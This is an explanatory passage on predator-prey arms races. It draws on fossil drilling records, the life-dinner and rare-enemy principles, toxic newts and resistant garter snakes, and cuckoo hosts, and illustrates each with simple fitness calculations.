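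Harper and Peck rejected grazing as an alternative explanation. Grazing animals can scrape small brachiopods off rocks, but large brachiopods live in Antarctica alongside as many as 600 sea urchins per square metre, compared with an average of 7.7 in a compilation of Caribbean surveys. Grazing should also favour fast growth to a safe size, which ought to be easiest in the tropics, where marine animals grow fastest. Harper and Peck also rejected competition for space, because Antarctic brachiopods grow large on very crowded parts of the sea floor.

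The case for shell-crushing predators is good but circumstantial. The main exceptions to the pattern, in modern Namibia and in the Caribbean during the Paleocene, occur where cold water rises from below, so temperature or food may also have affected the outcome. Harper and Peck also could not tell whether large species died out or their descendants became smaller.

In either case, the surviving brachiopods may gain some protection from being small. They contain little food, and they can fit into crevices or under corals where larger predators can't reach them. Harper and Peck describe evidence that brachiopods can be safe when they are too small to be worth attacking or too large to attack successfully. In shallow tropical water, only small size still seems to offer protection, and that protection is incomplete because drillers and sea urchins still kill small brachiopods.

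### Retreating from enemies

Harper and Peck's deeper tropical brachiopods show another way to remain large. Few brachiopods from below about 100 metres have repaired shell damage, which records attacks the animal survived. This suggests that shell-crushing predators are much less active there.

*Forbidden phenotypes and the limits of evolution* (Vermeij 2015) lists several body forms that were common in shallow seas during the Palaeozoic but now live mainly in deep or unproductive water. Besides the openly coiled snails described earlier, they include cephalopods with external shells, sponges with rigid skeletons, and relatives of starfish that stay permanently attached to the sea floor. In Vermeij's view, competitors and predators drove these forms out of shallow water, but nearly all survive somewhere.

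Animals that live in refuges have a smaller range and usually less food. Much of the deep sea is cold and poor in nutrients, which limits how quickly animals can grow and how active they can be. An animal in a crevice also can't grow larger than the space.

A refuge can also be temporary. Many young reef snails grow quickly under boulders or deep in sand while their shells are still thin, then thicken them at maturity. The hours when enemies are inactive can also serve as a refuge, but an animal that feeds only then has less time to feed.

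Retreating to a refuge can end an arms race for a very long time, but it protects the occupants only as long as enemies stay out. If an enemy arrives, as the green crab did in New England, the occupants may be poorly prepared to defend themselves.

### Moon snails and their prey

To test Vermeij's claim about passive defences, we need a long record of both successful and failed attacks, which moon snails left in the shells they drilled. A complete hole usually means that the snail killed its prey, and an incomplete one means that the attack failed.

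Kelley and Hansen examined more than 40,000 specimens from 14 rock levels along the Gulf and Atlantic coasts of the United States. The levels span more than 30 million years, from the Late Cretaceous to the early Oligocene, the epoch after the Eocene. A clam leaves two half-shells but a moon snail normally drills only one, so Kelley and Hansen doubled the share of drilled half-shells to estimate the share of clams killed. The table covers six of these levels.

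| Level and age | Clams drilled | Failed attempts on clams | Snails drilled | Failed attempts on snails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripley, Late Cretaceous | 13% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Brightseat, early Paleocene | 33% | 9% | 38% | 0% |
| Cook Mountain, middle Eocene | 29% | 6% | 16% | 5% |
| Moodys Branch, late Eocene | 9% | 18% | 11% | 26% |
| Red Bluff, early Oligocene | 23% | 19% | 12% | 3% |
| Byram, early Oligocene | 14% | 15% | 17% | 14% |

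Kelley and Hansen found that drilling became much more common within one to three million years of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, fell sharply in the late Eocene and partly recovered in the Oligocene. The drilling rate neither kept rising, as we would expect if escalation had made the danger grow steadily, nor rose and then levelled off, as we would expect if moon snails and their prey had reached parity.

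Failed drilling attempts did become more common. Across all the clams, they made up about 5% of attempts in the Cretaceous, 9% in the Paleocene, 11% in the Eocene and 17% in the Oligocene. The share of clam holes found in shells with more than one hole, another sign of unsuccessful drilling, rose from 0% to 3%, then 6% and then 15% over the same four periods. The increase among snails was less even. The high figure for snails at Moodys Branch comes almost entirely from species that lived on the surface, and only 2% of attempts on burrowing snails there failed.

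This fits Vermeij's claim that prey can gain the advantage in passive defence. But failed attempts don't explain why so many fewer clams were drilled in the late Eocene. If the failure rate at Moodys Branch had been 6%, as at Cook Mountain, moon snails would still have drilled only about 10% of the clams there, so they must have begun far fewer holes per clam. Moon snails may have been scarcer, or clams may have escaped before drilling started. Moon snails may also have ignored clams with thick shells, as in the example above. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but the fall in drilling coincided with a cooler climate and a decline in the diversity of molluscs.

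An incomplete hole also doesn't prove that the clam's defence stopped the attack. Something may have disturbed the moon snail, or the snail may have drilled badly. A clam that dug to safety before the drilling began would leave no trace of its escape in the record.

The share of drilled shells varies by place as well as over time. Across samples from the Cook Mountain level alone, it ranged from 7 to 39%. *High biogeographic and latitudinal variability in gastropod drilling predation on molluscs* warns that local differences and uneven sampling can obscure long-term trends. Part of the rise and fall between levels could therefore reflect where the shells came from.

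Vermeij (2002) also objected that counts of whole faunas combine animals with very different defences, so drilling might seem to decline simply because a well-defended family became more common. Kelley and Hansen (2006), in *Comparisons of class- and lower taxon-level patterns in naticid gastropod predation*, checked this in 28 faunas, extending the record to the Pleistocene, the epoch of the recent ice ages. Drilling rose and fell in much the same way in six of the eight common families they examined, but the success of defences changed separately in each group.

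That difference suggests that something widespread, such as the number of moon snails or the state of the environment, caused the changes in drilling. The changes in defence probably depended more on how each group of prey evolved. If attacks became more frequent, moon snails could kill more of a family even as it became better at resisting them.

The longer record also weakens the case for lasting progress by the prey, which seem to have gained an advantage for a time and then lost much of it. Kelley, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *Temporal patterns in the efficiency of naticid gastropod predators*, found that unsuccessful drilling reached 20% in the Oligocene but was mostly below 10% afterwards. Perhaps moon snails improved, or species with weaker defences became more common.

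Evidence that moon snails themselves improved is mixed. Kelley and Hansen expected the snails to become more consistent in where they drilled, since the right spot can save time, but found no such trend between the Cretaceous and the Oligocene. Earlier work suggested that the average size of species in three moon snail genera increased during the Cenozoic, which would have let them attack larger prey.

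### Whether limits on attackers last

Armour is most likely to stay ahead when something stops attack from improving, as in the earlier worked example, where attack could not rise above 1. In a 2015 paper, Vermeij examined 32 forms or abilities that seem possible but are absent from major groups or habitats. He argued that no constraint on form is absolute, which makes limits on attack harder to rely on.

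Vermeij argues that most constraints come from each animal's limited time and energy. These limits may ease if animals evolve better ways of acquiring energy, form partnerships with other organisms, or live in warmer places where many activities take less energy. Bodies can also evolve more parts that vary independently, so that an improvement in one part does less harm to the others.

Many limits in the history of life later disappeared. According to Vermeij, vertebrates had not yet evolved jaws and teeth about 450 million years ago, and many kinds of potent venom did not exist. A shell that was adequate then might have been useless against later enemies. Vermeij also notes that major groups have often exceeded earlier limits on size, so it is risky to assume that today's largest predators are the largest possible.

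This is a strong argument against permanent safety, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular arms race. A limit that evolution eventually overcomes somewhere may still hold in one lineage for millions of years. Drilling predators have lived in the sea for more than 500 million years, yet Vermeij knew of no unequivocal case of drilling in fresh water. A freshwater snail might therefore keep a shell that would be inadequate in the sea.

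Larger energy budgets can help the prey too. Vermeij expects them to lead to more active defences, such as fast escape or aggression, in place of passive ones. So even where armour works, prey may not rely on it in the long run.

### Defences that disappeared

Animals alive today make armour look more effective than it is. Suppose 64 lineages have heavy shells, and every 50 million years a new kind of predator wipes out half of the remaining lineages at random. After 200 million years, four are left. Each would still have only an even chance of surviving the next 50 million years, even though its shell would seem to have withstood every enemy.

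If survival depends partly on armour, the survivors will also differ from the lineages that died out. *Deep resilience* reports that many early molluscs had shells made of loosely organised mineral fibres, and that groups with stronger materials, such as mother-of-pearl, later replaced them. Anyone who looked only at the later groups would miss the failed designs and conclude that mollusc shells resist attack well.

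Harper and Peck's comparison reduces this problem because it starts with Jurassic brachiopods rather than those that survived. It shows that a shelled group could be widespread and large for a very long time and then lose its large members from an entire habitat.

Armoured groups can decline for reasons other than predation. Heavy armour might be a burden during a mass extinction, when food is scarce. If so, the species that dominated afterwards should have had weaker defences, and moon snails should have failed less often when attacking them. Kelley and colleagues made 16 comparisons across four extinctions. Failed attacks became significantly less common in two and significantly more common in two, so there is little sign that extinctions regularly removed the best-defended prey.

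The fossil record is also biased towards shelled prey, because shells preserve well and soft bodies usually don't. Prey that gave up armour and relied on speed, hiding or bad taste may have survived moon snails as well as the clams did, but they would have left no drilled shells to count.

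## Which side gets ahead: unequal stakes, and the case of toxic newts and resistant snakes

In the worked model, a successful attack lowered the prey's fitness by 4 units and raised the predator's by the same amount. Real stakes are seldom equal. A crushed snail will never breed again, while a crab that fails to crush a snail can look for another. This difference might decide which side is ahead when a race stops.

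### Running for life and running for dinner

Dawkins and Krebs used the life-dinner principle to argue that prey should usually be ahead. In their example, a rabbit outruns a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner, an image that Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle* traces to a fable by Aesop. A rabbit that loses one such race leaves no more offspring, but a fox can lose many and still breed, so selection against slowness should be stronger in rabbits than in foxes.

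We can add it to the worked model by doubling the prey's stake to 8 and leaving the predator's at 4. With *c* = 1, the conditions for rest become

8*P*(1 − *P*) = *u*  and  4*P*(1 − *P*) = *v*

so defence must be exactly twice attack. Trying values of *v* gives an answer near 0.84, which puts defence at about 1.68. Defence therefore settles near 1.7 and attack near 0.8, and about 30% of attacks succeed instead of 50%.

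Attack falls from its earlier level of 1 even though the predator's stake and costs have not changed. When defence is well ahead, a slightly better attack changes the result of fewer encounters, so it is worth less. The prey escape more often, but their total loss rises from 2.5, when their stake was 4, to 3.8, made up of 2.4 from attacks and 1.4 from the cost of defence.

Predators often fail, which fits the principle. In *The Dicey Dinner Dilemma*, Humphreys and Ruxton mention a sea star that eats less than 2% of the moving prey it targets and a crab spider that catches 1.6% of bumblebees, its preferred prey. Even lions usually catch fewer than half of the animals they detect.

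But predators could fail this often without prey having evolved faster, because giving up a chase can be a predator's best choice. Humphreys and Ruxton describe a chase that reaches a fork, where one path is safe and the other is dangerous for both animals. Suppose the predator catches the prey half the time on the safe path. On the dangerous path, the prey has a 20% chance of a fatal accident and, if the predator follows, a separate 40% chance of capture. A predator that follows therefore gets a meal 52% of the time (0.2 + 0.4 − 0.08). If the risk of injury outweighs 52% of the value of a meal, the predator should give up. The prey should then take the dangerous path, where its chance of dying is 20% instead of 50%.

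Peter Abrams raised a more basic objection in 1986, that predators which fail often enough also die, only more slowly. Dawkins and Krebs had accepted this but thought unsuccessful foxes might breed before they starved.

### When predators are rare

Dawkins himself gave a counterargument in 1982, the rare-enemy principle. If predators are scarce compared with their prey, any one prey animal seldom meets a predator and so seldom benefits from a better defence, but every predator has to catch prey.

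In the worked model, the prey's stake depends on how much it loses in a fatal attack (the life-dinner principle) and how many attacks it can expect (the rare-enemy principle).

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, worked out what happens when the two principles pull in opposite directions. They compared how much a small change in attack success would lengthen the life of each animal. Let each predator make *a* attacks per unit of time, of which a share *p* succeed, and let there be *R* prey for every predator. The death rates are

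prey: *m* + *ap*/*R*

predator: *n* + *b*/(*ap*)

Here *m* and *n* are the death rates from everything else, and *b* is the predator's sensitivity to hunger. Selection is stronger on the prey when

*b* < (*ap*)² × *n* / (*mR*)

This condition means that selection is stronger on whichever species has a larger share of its deaths caused by the contest, whether through capture or hunger. In one example, *m*, *n* and *a* are 1, *p* is one half and *b* is 0.1.

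| Prey per predator | Prey deaths from predation | Predator deaths from hunger | Stronger selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17% | On prey |
| 2.5 | 17% | 17% | Equal |
| 10 | 5% | 17% | On predators |

In every row, prey that fail to escape die, while predators that fail to catch them only miss a meal. Yet with ten prey per predator, selection is about three and a half times as strong on the predator.

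If nothing else kills either species, selection is equally strong on both, even if the predator can survive long periods without food. A predator that rarely starves already lives a long time, so it needs a larger increase in lifespan than a short-lived predator to gain the same percentage.

Humphreys and Ruxton cite a similar argument by Carlsson, Sarnelle and Strayer that selection should be stronger on prey than on a predator when the predator is the prey's main cause of death but hardly depends on them for food. If the predator depends heavily on prey that mostly die of other causes, selection should be stronger on the predator.

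In their second model, McLean and colleagues let running speed evolve in both species, with the faster animal winning each encounter. The gap in speed often settled at a constant size. Predators ended up ahead when prey greatly outnumbered them, and in some cases nearly every attack succeeded. When prey were less numerous, they ended up ahead, but attack success never fell close to zero. Predators that almost never catch anything are under strong selection to improve, while numerous prey may be under little selection even if every attack is fatal.

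The model assumes that speed has no drawbacks, so both species keep getting faster after the gap between them has settled. This means it can explain a constant rate of attack success, but not a settled defence. It also keeps both population sizes fixed and leaves out other predators and prey. Within those limits, it is a good argument against assuming that prey must be ahead because they have more to lose. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often greatly.

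### A poison and the snakes that resist it

Some prey are deadly, so a predator that attacks them also risks its life. The best-studied are newts of the genus *Taricha*, which live along the Pacific coast of North America and have the nerve poison tetrodotoxin in their skin. A single newt can contain 14 milligrams, enough to kill 10 to 20 people, according to *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution* (Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie, 2008). In some places, the common garter snake (*Thamnophis sirtalis*) can swallow such newts whole.

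Nerve and muscle cells work by letting sodium ions rush in through pores called sodium channels. Tetrodotoxin fits into the outer mouth of the pore and blocks it. The nerves then can't send signals, the muscles can't contract, and the animal may die of paralysis.

Resistant snakes have different amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, at the mouth of the pore, so the toxin binds less tightly. An animal has several kinds of sodium channel, and every kind the toxin can reach needs protection. Gendreau, Hornsby and colleagues (2021), in *Gene Conversion Facilitates the Adaptive Evolution of Self-Resistance in Highly Toxic Newts*, report that six of the garter snake's nine channel genes have resistant changes. The other three are for channels in the brain, which the blood-brain barrier presumably protects. Channels in the heart and in nerves outside the brain became resistant before those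 in muscle, which evolved resistance only in snakes that ate highly toxic amphibians.

The newts also have to survive their own poison, and all six of their channel genes have changes that make them resistant to it. Newts evolved a milder toxicity about 30 million years ago. Gendreau and colleagues attribute the extreme toxicity of *Taricha* to a later arms race with garter snakes.

### What resistance costs the snakes

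The mouth of the pore also helps control the flow of sodium, so a change that keeps the toxin out may make the channel work less well. *Large‐effect mutations generate trade‐off between predatory and locomotor ability during arms race* (Hague, Toledo and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two lineages of garter snake that evolved resistance separately.

In California, the most resistant version of the muscle channel has four changed amino acids. Blocking half of these channels took 260 times as much toxin as blocking half of the ancestral ones. Newborn snakes with two copies of this version crawled more slowly along a racetrack than newborns with the ancestral channel. In the Pacific Northwest, where the resistant channels have fewer changes, Hague and colleagues found no relationship between a snake's version of the channel and its speed. An earlier study there found that more resistant snakes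 were slower, so resistance in that region may slow snakes in a way that doesn't involve this channel.

del Carlo, Reimche and colleagues (2023), in *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels of predatory snakes*, found that each of the California channels let through about half as much sodium current as the ancestral type. Muscles from resistant common garter snakes twitched with about a fifth of the force of muscles from sensitive ones. In a related species that had evolved different changes, the force was about a third.

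The two studies differ on how the changes impair the channel. The 2018 study found that the California version needed a larger change in voltage to open, but del Carlo and colleagues found no such difference. This may be because they put the snake's changes into a rat channel, while the 2018 study used a snake channel.

Weak muscles in the laboratory don't establish that resistant snakes leave fewer offspring, but two other findings suggest that resistance is a burden where snakes don't need it. Faster garter snakes survive better in some populations, and in California the resistant channel becomes rare within about 150 kilometres as newts become less toxic. The burden also seems to be greatest at the highest level of resistance, and this pattern is what makes the worked model settle.

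### Ten mismatched places

In the 2008 study, Hanifin and colleagues compared newts and snakes from 28 localities between British Columbia and southern California. They estimated how much toxin each of 383 newts had in its skin. For the snakes, they used earlier measurements of how much different doses slowed their crawling, and adjusted these for body size and for the weaker effect of swallowed toxin.

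Hanifin and colleagues could then estimate what would happen if an average snake ate any of the newts sampled at its own locality. A snake slowed to less than 15% of its normal speed is helpless or dying, and the newt escapes, while a snake that keeps more than 85% of its speed is effectively unharmed, and the newt dies. They called a locality mismatched if every newt sampled there would slow the average snake to below 15%, or if every one would leave it above 85%.

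Ten of the 28 localities were mismatched, and the snakes were ahead in all ten. No locality had newts toxic enough to disable every snake that ate one. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the life-dinner principle. It also counts against Vermeij's view that escalation favours prey in passive defences such as toxicity.

Not all ten localities count as victories for the snakes, however. At six of them, the newts had little or no toxin, and the snakes had only about the slight resistance that their ancestors probably had, which was more than enough. These populations may never have entered an arms race, or they may have entered one and both traits later declined because of their drawbacks.

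The other four localities are in the San Francisco Bay Area and the central Sierra Nevada. The newts there are moderately to highly toxic, but the snakes are the most resistant known and can eat them unharmed. Toxicity and resistance are both far above their ancestral levels, which suggests that the two species escalated together until the snakes got ahead. The snakes in the two areas are related, so Hanifin and colleagues think this happened once or possibly twice. That is much weaker evidence for a general advantage to predators than the count of ten suggests. Some samples were also small, as few as two newts at a site, so a few highly toxic newts could have been missed.

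Several things could have put the snakes ahead. One is that a snake may die if it attacks a newt too toxic for it, which is a much greater loss than a missed meal. If we swap the stakes in the worked model, so that the predator has 8 at stake and the prey has 4, attack settles near 1.7 and defence near 0.8, and about 70% of attacks succeed.

Genetics may also have helped the snakes. A few changes to one channel can make a snake far more resistant, so a population could overtake its prey in one or a few steps. Biologists don't know which genes newts need to make tetrodotoxin, but making a similar poison, saxitoxin, involves up to 26 genes. Newts may also need ingredients from their surroundings to make their toxin. We can't tell from the newt case how much each of these differences mattered. *The Genetic Architecture of Venom Resistance* points out that most traits involved in contests between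 species depend on many genes, unlike the few channels involved here, so sudden escapes may be less common elsewhere.

### How a mismatch suspends a race

Suppose the newts at one site have between 1 and 3 milligrams of toxin each, and the least resistant snake could swallow 40 milligrams without slowing down. A newt with 3 milligrams dies just as surely as a newt with 1, so extra toxin doesn't help it against these snakes. Nor does extra resistance help the snakes, since one that can tolerate 80 milligrams eats the same newts as one that can tolerate 40. Because these differences no longer affect which animals survive an encounter, selection between the two species stops and the arms race ends.

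Shells are less prone to this kind of failure, because even a moon snail that can drill any clam has to spend longer on a thicker one. A snake that is immune to the toxin of all the local newts has no such reason to avoid the more toxic ones.

The worked model shows the same effect with less extreme numbers. When attack and defence are equal and the stake is 4, an extra unit of either is worth 1. It is worth 0.42 when the gap is two units, and only 0.03 when the gap is five. Selection weakens on the losing side as well as the winning one, because a small improvement can't save an animal that is so far behind.

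The drawbacks of both traits remain, though. If a snake has much more resistance than it needs and is slower as a result, less resistant snakes should do better. If making toxin has drawbacks for newts, less toxic newts should do better too, unless the toxin is useful for some other reason. Both traits may then decline until some newts can again harm some snakes, and the race could restart. So a mismatch can stop a race, but the fact that neither side is responding to the other doesn't make it an evolutionarily stable strategy.

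A new mutation or the arrival of more toxic newts could also restart the race. Newts at Benton, Oregon, are far more toxic than those at the four Californian localities, so the Californian newts don't seem to have reached a physical limit on toxicity. For these reasons, Hanifin and colleagues say that the snakes have escaped "at least temporarily".

Biologists found no direct sign that toxin and resistance are declining where populations have escaped. If both traits were declining, we might expect intermediate levels of them in some mismatched localities, but none had them. With only ten mismatched localities, and only one or two separate escapes among them, biologists could easily have missed that stage. They would need to measure the same Californian populations over many generations to find out whether the mismatch lasts.

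### Protection from most predators

The newts at the four localities have lost almost all their protection against garter snakes, but the same dose of toxin still gives them high relative security against most other attackers. Del Carlo and colleagues explain that tetrodotoxin paralyses or kills virtually all of a newt's potential predators.

Suppose a newt faces four attacks before it breeds, three by ordinary predators and one by a garter snake, and that each would kill an undefended newt half the time. Without toxin, its chance of surviving all four is about 6%. If the toxin always stops the ordinary predators but never the snake, the chance is 50%. If it also stopped the snake, the newt would always survive. The snake's resistance therefore halves the newt's chances, but a toxic newt is still eight times as likely to survive as one without toxin.

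Ordinary predators can therefore keep a population toxic after snakes have stopped selecting for toxicity. Hanifin and colleagues suggest that other predators, including those that attack newts early in life, may also have favoured the first increases in toxin. But these predators would favour only enough toxin to stop them. Newts left with more than this by an earlier arms race with snakes could become less toxic and still be safe from most predators.

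The snakes' effect on newt evolution depends on how many newts they eat. Garter snakes eat newts only occasionally, along with other amphibians, according to the 2018 study by Hague and colleagues. If snakes cause only a small share of newt deaths, the rare-enemy principle applies, and newts may have been under little selection to keep up with them. The newts would then have lost the race with the snakes but kept most of the benefit of their poison.

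### Whether the newts are responding to the snakes

Strict coevolution requires the newts to evolve in response to the snakes, as well as the snakes in response to the newts. The usual evidence is geographical. Across the 28 localities, snakes tend to be more resistant where newts are more toxic. But that pattern would also appear if newt toxicity varied for some other reason and the snakes adapted to the local newts.

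In *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey population structure*, Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020) measured toxin in newts and resistance in snakes at nine sites along 611 kilometres of the coast of Washington and Oregon to try to distinguish between these possibilities. They found that toxin and resistance overlapped enough at every site for selection to act on both species. On average, the snakes were somewhat more resistant than an even match required.

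They also compared stretches of DNA that selection probably doesn't affect. Differences in this DNA mainly reflect how closely populations are related and how much they interbreed. If newts had adapted to their local snakes, their toxicity should follow the snakes' resistance more closely than it follows the newts' own ancestry.

Hague and colleagues found that the main pattern of relatedness among the newt populations accounted for 81.5% of the variation in their toxin. Once they allowed for relatedness, snake resistance explained none of the remaining variation. Newt toxin, however, accounted for about half of the variation in snake resistance, while the snakes' own ancestry and the local climate were not significant predictors.

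The locations of these changes along the coast agree with this. Newt toxicity changes most steeply only 19 kilometres from where newt ancestry does. Snake resistance changes most steeply 64 kilometres from where newt toxicity does, but 310 kilometres from where snake ancestry does.

So the snakes have clearly adapted to the newts, but there is much less evidence that the newts have adapted to the snakes. By contrast, in the case of the periwinkle and the green crab, biologists have good evidence that the prey responded but not that the predator did.

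Hague and colleagues still think the arms race probably produced the extreme toxin and resistance in central Oregon, and that interbreeding then spread genes for toxicity into neighbouring populations. In that case, toxicity would follow ancestry even though snakes had originally selected for it. The study can't rule out a role for the environment, because it has only nine sites, arranged roughly from north to south, and newt ancestry and climate both change along that line.

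The finding weakens one interpretation of the 2008 map. Hanifin and colleagues read the localities as stages of a single process, in which newts and snakes begin with low levels of toxin and resistance and escalate together until, in some places, the snakes escape. If interbreeding causes much of the variation in toxin levels, a site may have moderate levels because it lies between a toxic population and a harmless one, not because it is partway through an arms race. The 2020 study doesn't test the four apparent escapes, because all of them are in California.

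Newts and garter snakes are still among the strongest candidates for a coevolutionary race over poison. *Preying dangerously*, a 2022 study of lizards that eat black widow spiders, notes that biologists have rarely shown contests between predators and chemically defended or venomous animals to be coevolutionary.

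## How to tell a settled defence from a delayed response

If the newts at one site had carried the same dose of toxin for centuries, there would be two possible explanations. Newts with more or less toxin might leave fewer offspring, or a better defence might be possible but not have evolved yet. Biologists call the delay between a new threat and the evolved response evolutionary lag.

Much of the debate over these explanations concerns brood parasites, birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests. A common cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest soon after hatching, and the host parents then feed it for about five weeks. Many hosts throw out eggs unlike their own, and the cuckoos that parasitise them have evolved matching eggs. But the dunnock, a favourite host in Britain, lays plain blue eggs and accepts the cuckoo's pale brown, spotted ones. Davies (1999) points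 out in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* that cuckoos parasitise dunnocks about as often as they parasitise hosts that have evolved to reject cuckoo eggs.

### When accepting a cuckoo's egg pays

The equilibrium explanation is that some birds do better by accepting foreign eggs, because birds that reject eggs sometimes throw out their own. Davies calculates the break-even point between accepting and rejecting for reed warblers, whose cuckoos lay eggs that match the warblers' own fairly well.

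A reed warbler usually lays four eggs, and the cuckoo replaces one of them with its own. If the warbler accepts the cuckoo's egg, it raises none of its own young. If it tries to reject the egg, it picks the wrong one 30% of the time and then also raises none. The other 70% of the time it removes the cuckoo's egg but cracks an average of half an egg of its own, which leaves 2.5. Trying to reject the egg therefore leaves the warbler with an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs.

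Davies assumes that rejecters also make mistakes in 30% of nests without a cuckoo egg, and lose 1.2 eggs each time. Their average across all nests without a cuckoo egg is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.64.

| | Warbler accepts | Warbler rejects |
|---|---|---|
| No cuckoo egg in the nest | 4 | 3.64 |
| Cuckoo egg in the nest | 0 | 1.75 |

If cuckoos parasitise a share *p* of nests, the two types do equally well when

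4(1 − *p*) = 3.64(1 − *p*) + 1.75*p*

which gives a *p* of about 17%. (Davies rounds 3.64 to 3.6 and gets 19%.) When cuckoos use 10% of nests, accepters average 3.6 eggs and rejecters 3.45. When cuckoos use 25%, accepters average 3.0 and rejecters 3.17.

At Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire, cuckoos laid in 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985 but only 9% in 1986, and the rate across Britain was 6%. Accepting a well-matched egg is therefore usually better, unless the warbler has signs that a cuckoo has visited. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, report that in 1985 and 1986 warblers rejected only one of 25 matching model eggs, but nine of 23 after seeing a model cuckoo at the nest.

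The calculation's weak point is its assumption about mistakes in nests without a cuckoo egg. Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues, in *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, checked nests daily in eight populations of seven European species and counted the eggs that vanished. They treated every loss as a mistake by the parents, although predators and accidents also remove eggs, so their figures probably overstate how many eggs are lost to parents' mistakes.

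They used a simpler formula, which assumes that rejecters always succeed in removing the parasite's egg:

*p* = *e* / ((*F* − 1)(1 − *c*))

Here *e* is the average number of its own eggs that a rejecter loses by mistake, *F* is the number of eggs in a full clutch, and *c* is the share of the host's remaining young that survive alongside the parasite's chick. If a full clutch has four eggs, a rejecter loses an average of 0.06 of an egg, and none of the remaining young survive, the break-even rate is 2%. If half of them survive, the rate doubles to 4%, because accepting the parasite does less harm.

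In five of the species, eggs vanished from fewer than 1% of nests, and the break-even rate was at most 1.2%. Cuckoos parasitised enough nests for rejection to pay in seven of the eight populations. The exception was a Spanish population of reed warblers, where cuckoos used 2% of nests and estimates of the break-even rate ran from 2.9 to 23.3%. The estimates vary so much because they depend on how many birds ever reject eggs. If only a few do, those few must have made all the mistakes. Mistaken rejection could therefore explain why some reed warblers accept cuckoo eggs, but it is too rare to explain acceptance in most hosts.

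### Other reasons to accept

Rejection can harm the host in other ways. The Jacobin cuckoo of South Africa lays a white egg twice the size of the speckled eggs of its host, the Cape bulbul. The bulbul can't lift the egg or break its thick shell, so it can avoid raising the cuckoo only by abandoning the nest and starting again. Kruger (2011), in *Brood parasitism selects for no defence in a cuckoo host*, put field and experimental data into a simulation and found that bulbuls do better to stay.

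According to National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes “meh”*, a pair of bulbuls has a 73% chance of raising at least one chick in a season, but only 19% if there is a cuckoo in the nest. A pair that leaves can start again, but a new nest is riskier later in the season. Predators attack about 20% of nests in August and 90% in December, and the chance of a cuckoo laying in a new nest rises from almost nothing to about 40% by November. Many cuckoo eggs are also laid too late to hatch in time, so a bulbul that left might abandon a healthy clutch.

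This is good evidence that the bulbuls' acceptance is at equilibrium, because Kruger compared it with the alternative actually open to them. Bulbuls still defend themselves by attacking any cuckoo that comes near.

A population can also settle with a mixture of accepters and rejecters. Davies describes a 1993 model by Fugo Takasu and colleagues in which cuckoos raise fewer young as rejection spreads among the hosts, so cuckoos become scarcer. Parasitism may then fall to the break-even rate before every host is a rejecter, and rejection stops spreading.

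Sometimes the best response depends on how the host learns. Dawkins and Krebs wondered why cuckoo hosts that are so good at detecting cuckoo eggs are so bad at detecting cuckoo chicks. Davies describes Arnon Lotem's answer. A host that learns to recognise its eggs from its first clutch will see some of its own even if a cuckoo has visited. But a common cuckoo chick is soon alone in the nest, so a host that learned to recognise chicks from such a brood would learn to recognise only the cuckoo, and would reject its own young in every later year. Lotem calculated that accepting any chick works better than learning to recognise chicks this way.

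A host that could recognise its own chicks without learning would do better still. So acceptance is the best of the rules Lotem compared, but another rule could replace it if hosts evolved a new way of recognising chicks.

### Hosts that have not caught up

The best evidence for lag comes from the brown-headed cowbird, a North American brood parasite. It spread across the continent over about two hundred years as people cleared forests for farmland, and it met many forest species for the first time. Grassland and scrub species had lived with it for much longer.

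Davies reports that Hosoi and Rothstein found stronger defences in these older hosts than in the new ones, even after allowing for how many young each species loses to cowbirds. Among the older hosts, species that lose more young also reject more, but the new hosts show no such relationship. We would expect both results if the new hosts have not had time to adapt. Habitat might explain why the new hosts reject less, since they all live in forests, but it doesn't so easily explain why their defences are unrelated to their losses.

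Other comparisons fit both explanations. In experiments with eggs that didn't resemble the hosts' own, 27 of 51 cowbird hosts rejected fewer than a quarter of them, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts. Only five of the cowbird hosts had intermediate rates, compared with 17 of the cuckoo hosts. If lag is the reason, many cowbird hosts haven't begun to respond, and in those that have, rejection spreads quickly because cowbirds parasitise so many nests. But Takasu later modelled a parasite with many hosts and got a similar split at equilibrium. In the model, the hosts that suffer most evolve rejection, the parasites decline, and the remaining hosts no longer lose enough young for selection to favour rejection.

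Stokke and colleagues think lag is the most plausible explanation for most cowbird hosts that accept the parasite's eggs, because many of these hosts are parasitised very often and the eggs look quite unlike their own. Davies expects nature to contain both settled and lagging hosts, and the evidence supports that. Kruger's bulbuls are settled and the new cowbird hosts are lagging, even though both accept eggs that look nothing like their own.

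### When the enemy disappears

If a defence's drawbacks keep it from getting stronger, it should weaken once it has nothing to protect against. Reed warblers at Wicken Fen seem to fit this well. Between 1985 and 2012, the share of nests with cuckoo eggs fell from more than a fifth to 1%. Thorogood and Davies found that warblers rejected 31 of 42 model eggs that looked unlike their own in 1985 and 1986, 32 of 126 in 1997 and 11 of 59 in 2012. They also mobbed model cuckoos less often. Their responses to model jays and sparrowhawks didn't change, so they hadn't become less aggressive in general.

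But individual warblers were probably defending their nests less because they had less reason to expect a cuckoo, not because they had evolved. Rejection declined too fast for genetic change alone, according to an earlier calculation, and the whole decline was within the range of behaviour that warblers had shown in a single year. The decline therefore fits the idea that the act of rejecting has drawbacks, but it is weak evidence on whether the *ability* to reject has them.

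Armour in the threespine stickleback, a small fish, does decline genetically. Marine sticklebacks typically have about 33 bony plates along each side, which help protect them from predatory fish, but many lake populations descended from them have fewer than ten. Sea-run sticklebacks colonised a lake in Alaska after poisoning killed its original population in 1982. According to *Contemporary Evolution of an At‐Risk Stickleback Population During a Severe Drought*, 96% of the lake's fish had complete armour in 1990 but only 40% did in 1993.

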